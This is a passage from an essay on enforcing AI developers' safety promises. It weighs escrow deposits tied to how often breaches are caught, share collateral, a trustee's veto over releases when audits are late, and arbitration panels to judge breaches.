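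The deposit would be about a tenth of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand. If the developer could earn 10% a year on the money and the escrow account paid 4%, the deposit would cost it $800 million a year. If a lenient judge caught only 20% of breaches, the deposit would have to be about $67 billion and would cost $4 billion a year. A judge who catches more breaches therefore reduces what an honest company spends on the promise, while also making the promise harder for a dishonest company to break.

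The developer could deposit its own shares instead of cash. If releasing a model early made the company much more valuable, the deposited shares would be worth more too, so the penalty would grow with the temptation. The developer could also agree in advance to give an independent trustee a veto over new releases if a required audit was late, until the audit appeared. This would apply Aghion and Bolton's idea to safety, and a rich company could not simply pay to keep control.

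All these designs need someone to decide whether a breach has occurred, and the parties may never agree on who. The developer would want a judge who understood its difficulties, while anyone due to receive the forfeited money would have a reason to find a breach. An embedded evaluator would know the most but might lose access by ruling against the developer. One solution, used in commercial arbitration, is for each side to pick a judge and for those two to pick a third. The forfeited money could go to a charity with no role in choosing the judges. The panel would still depend on the developer for most of the facts, so the contract would have to count a refusal to provide them as a breach.
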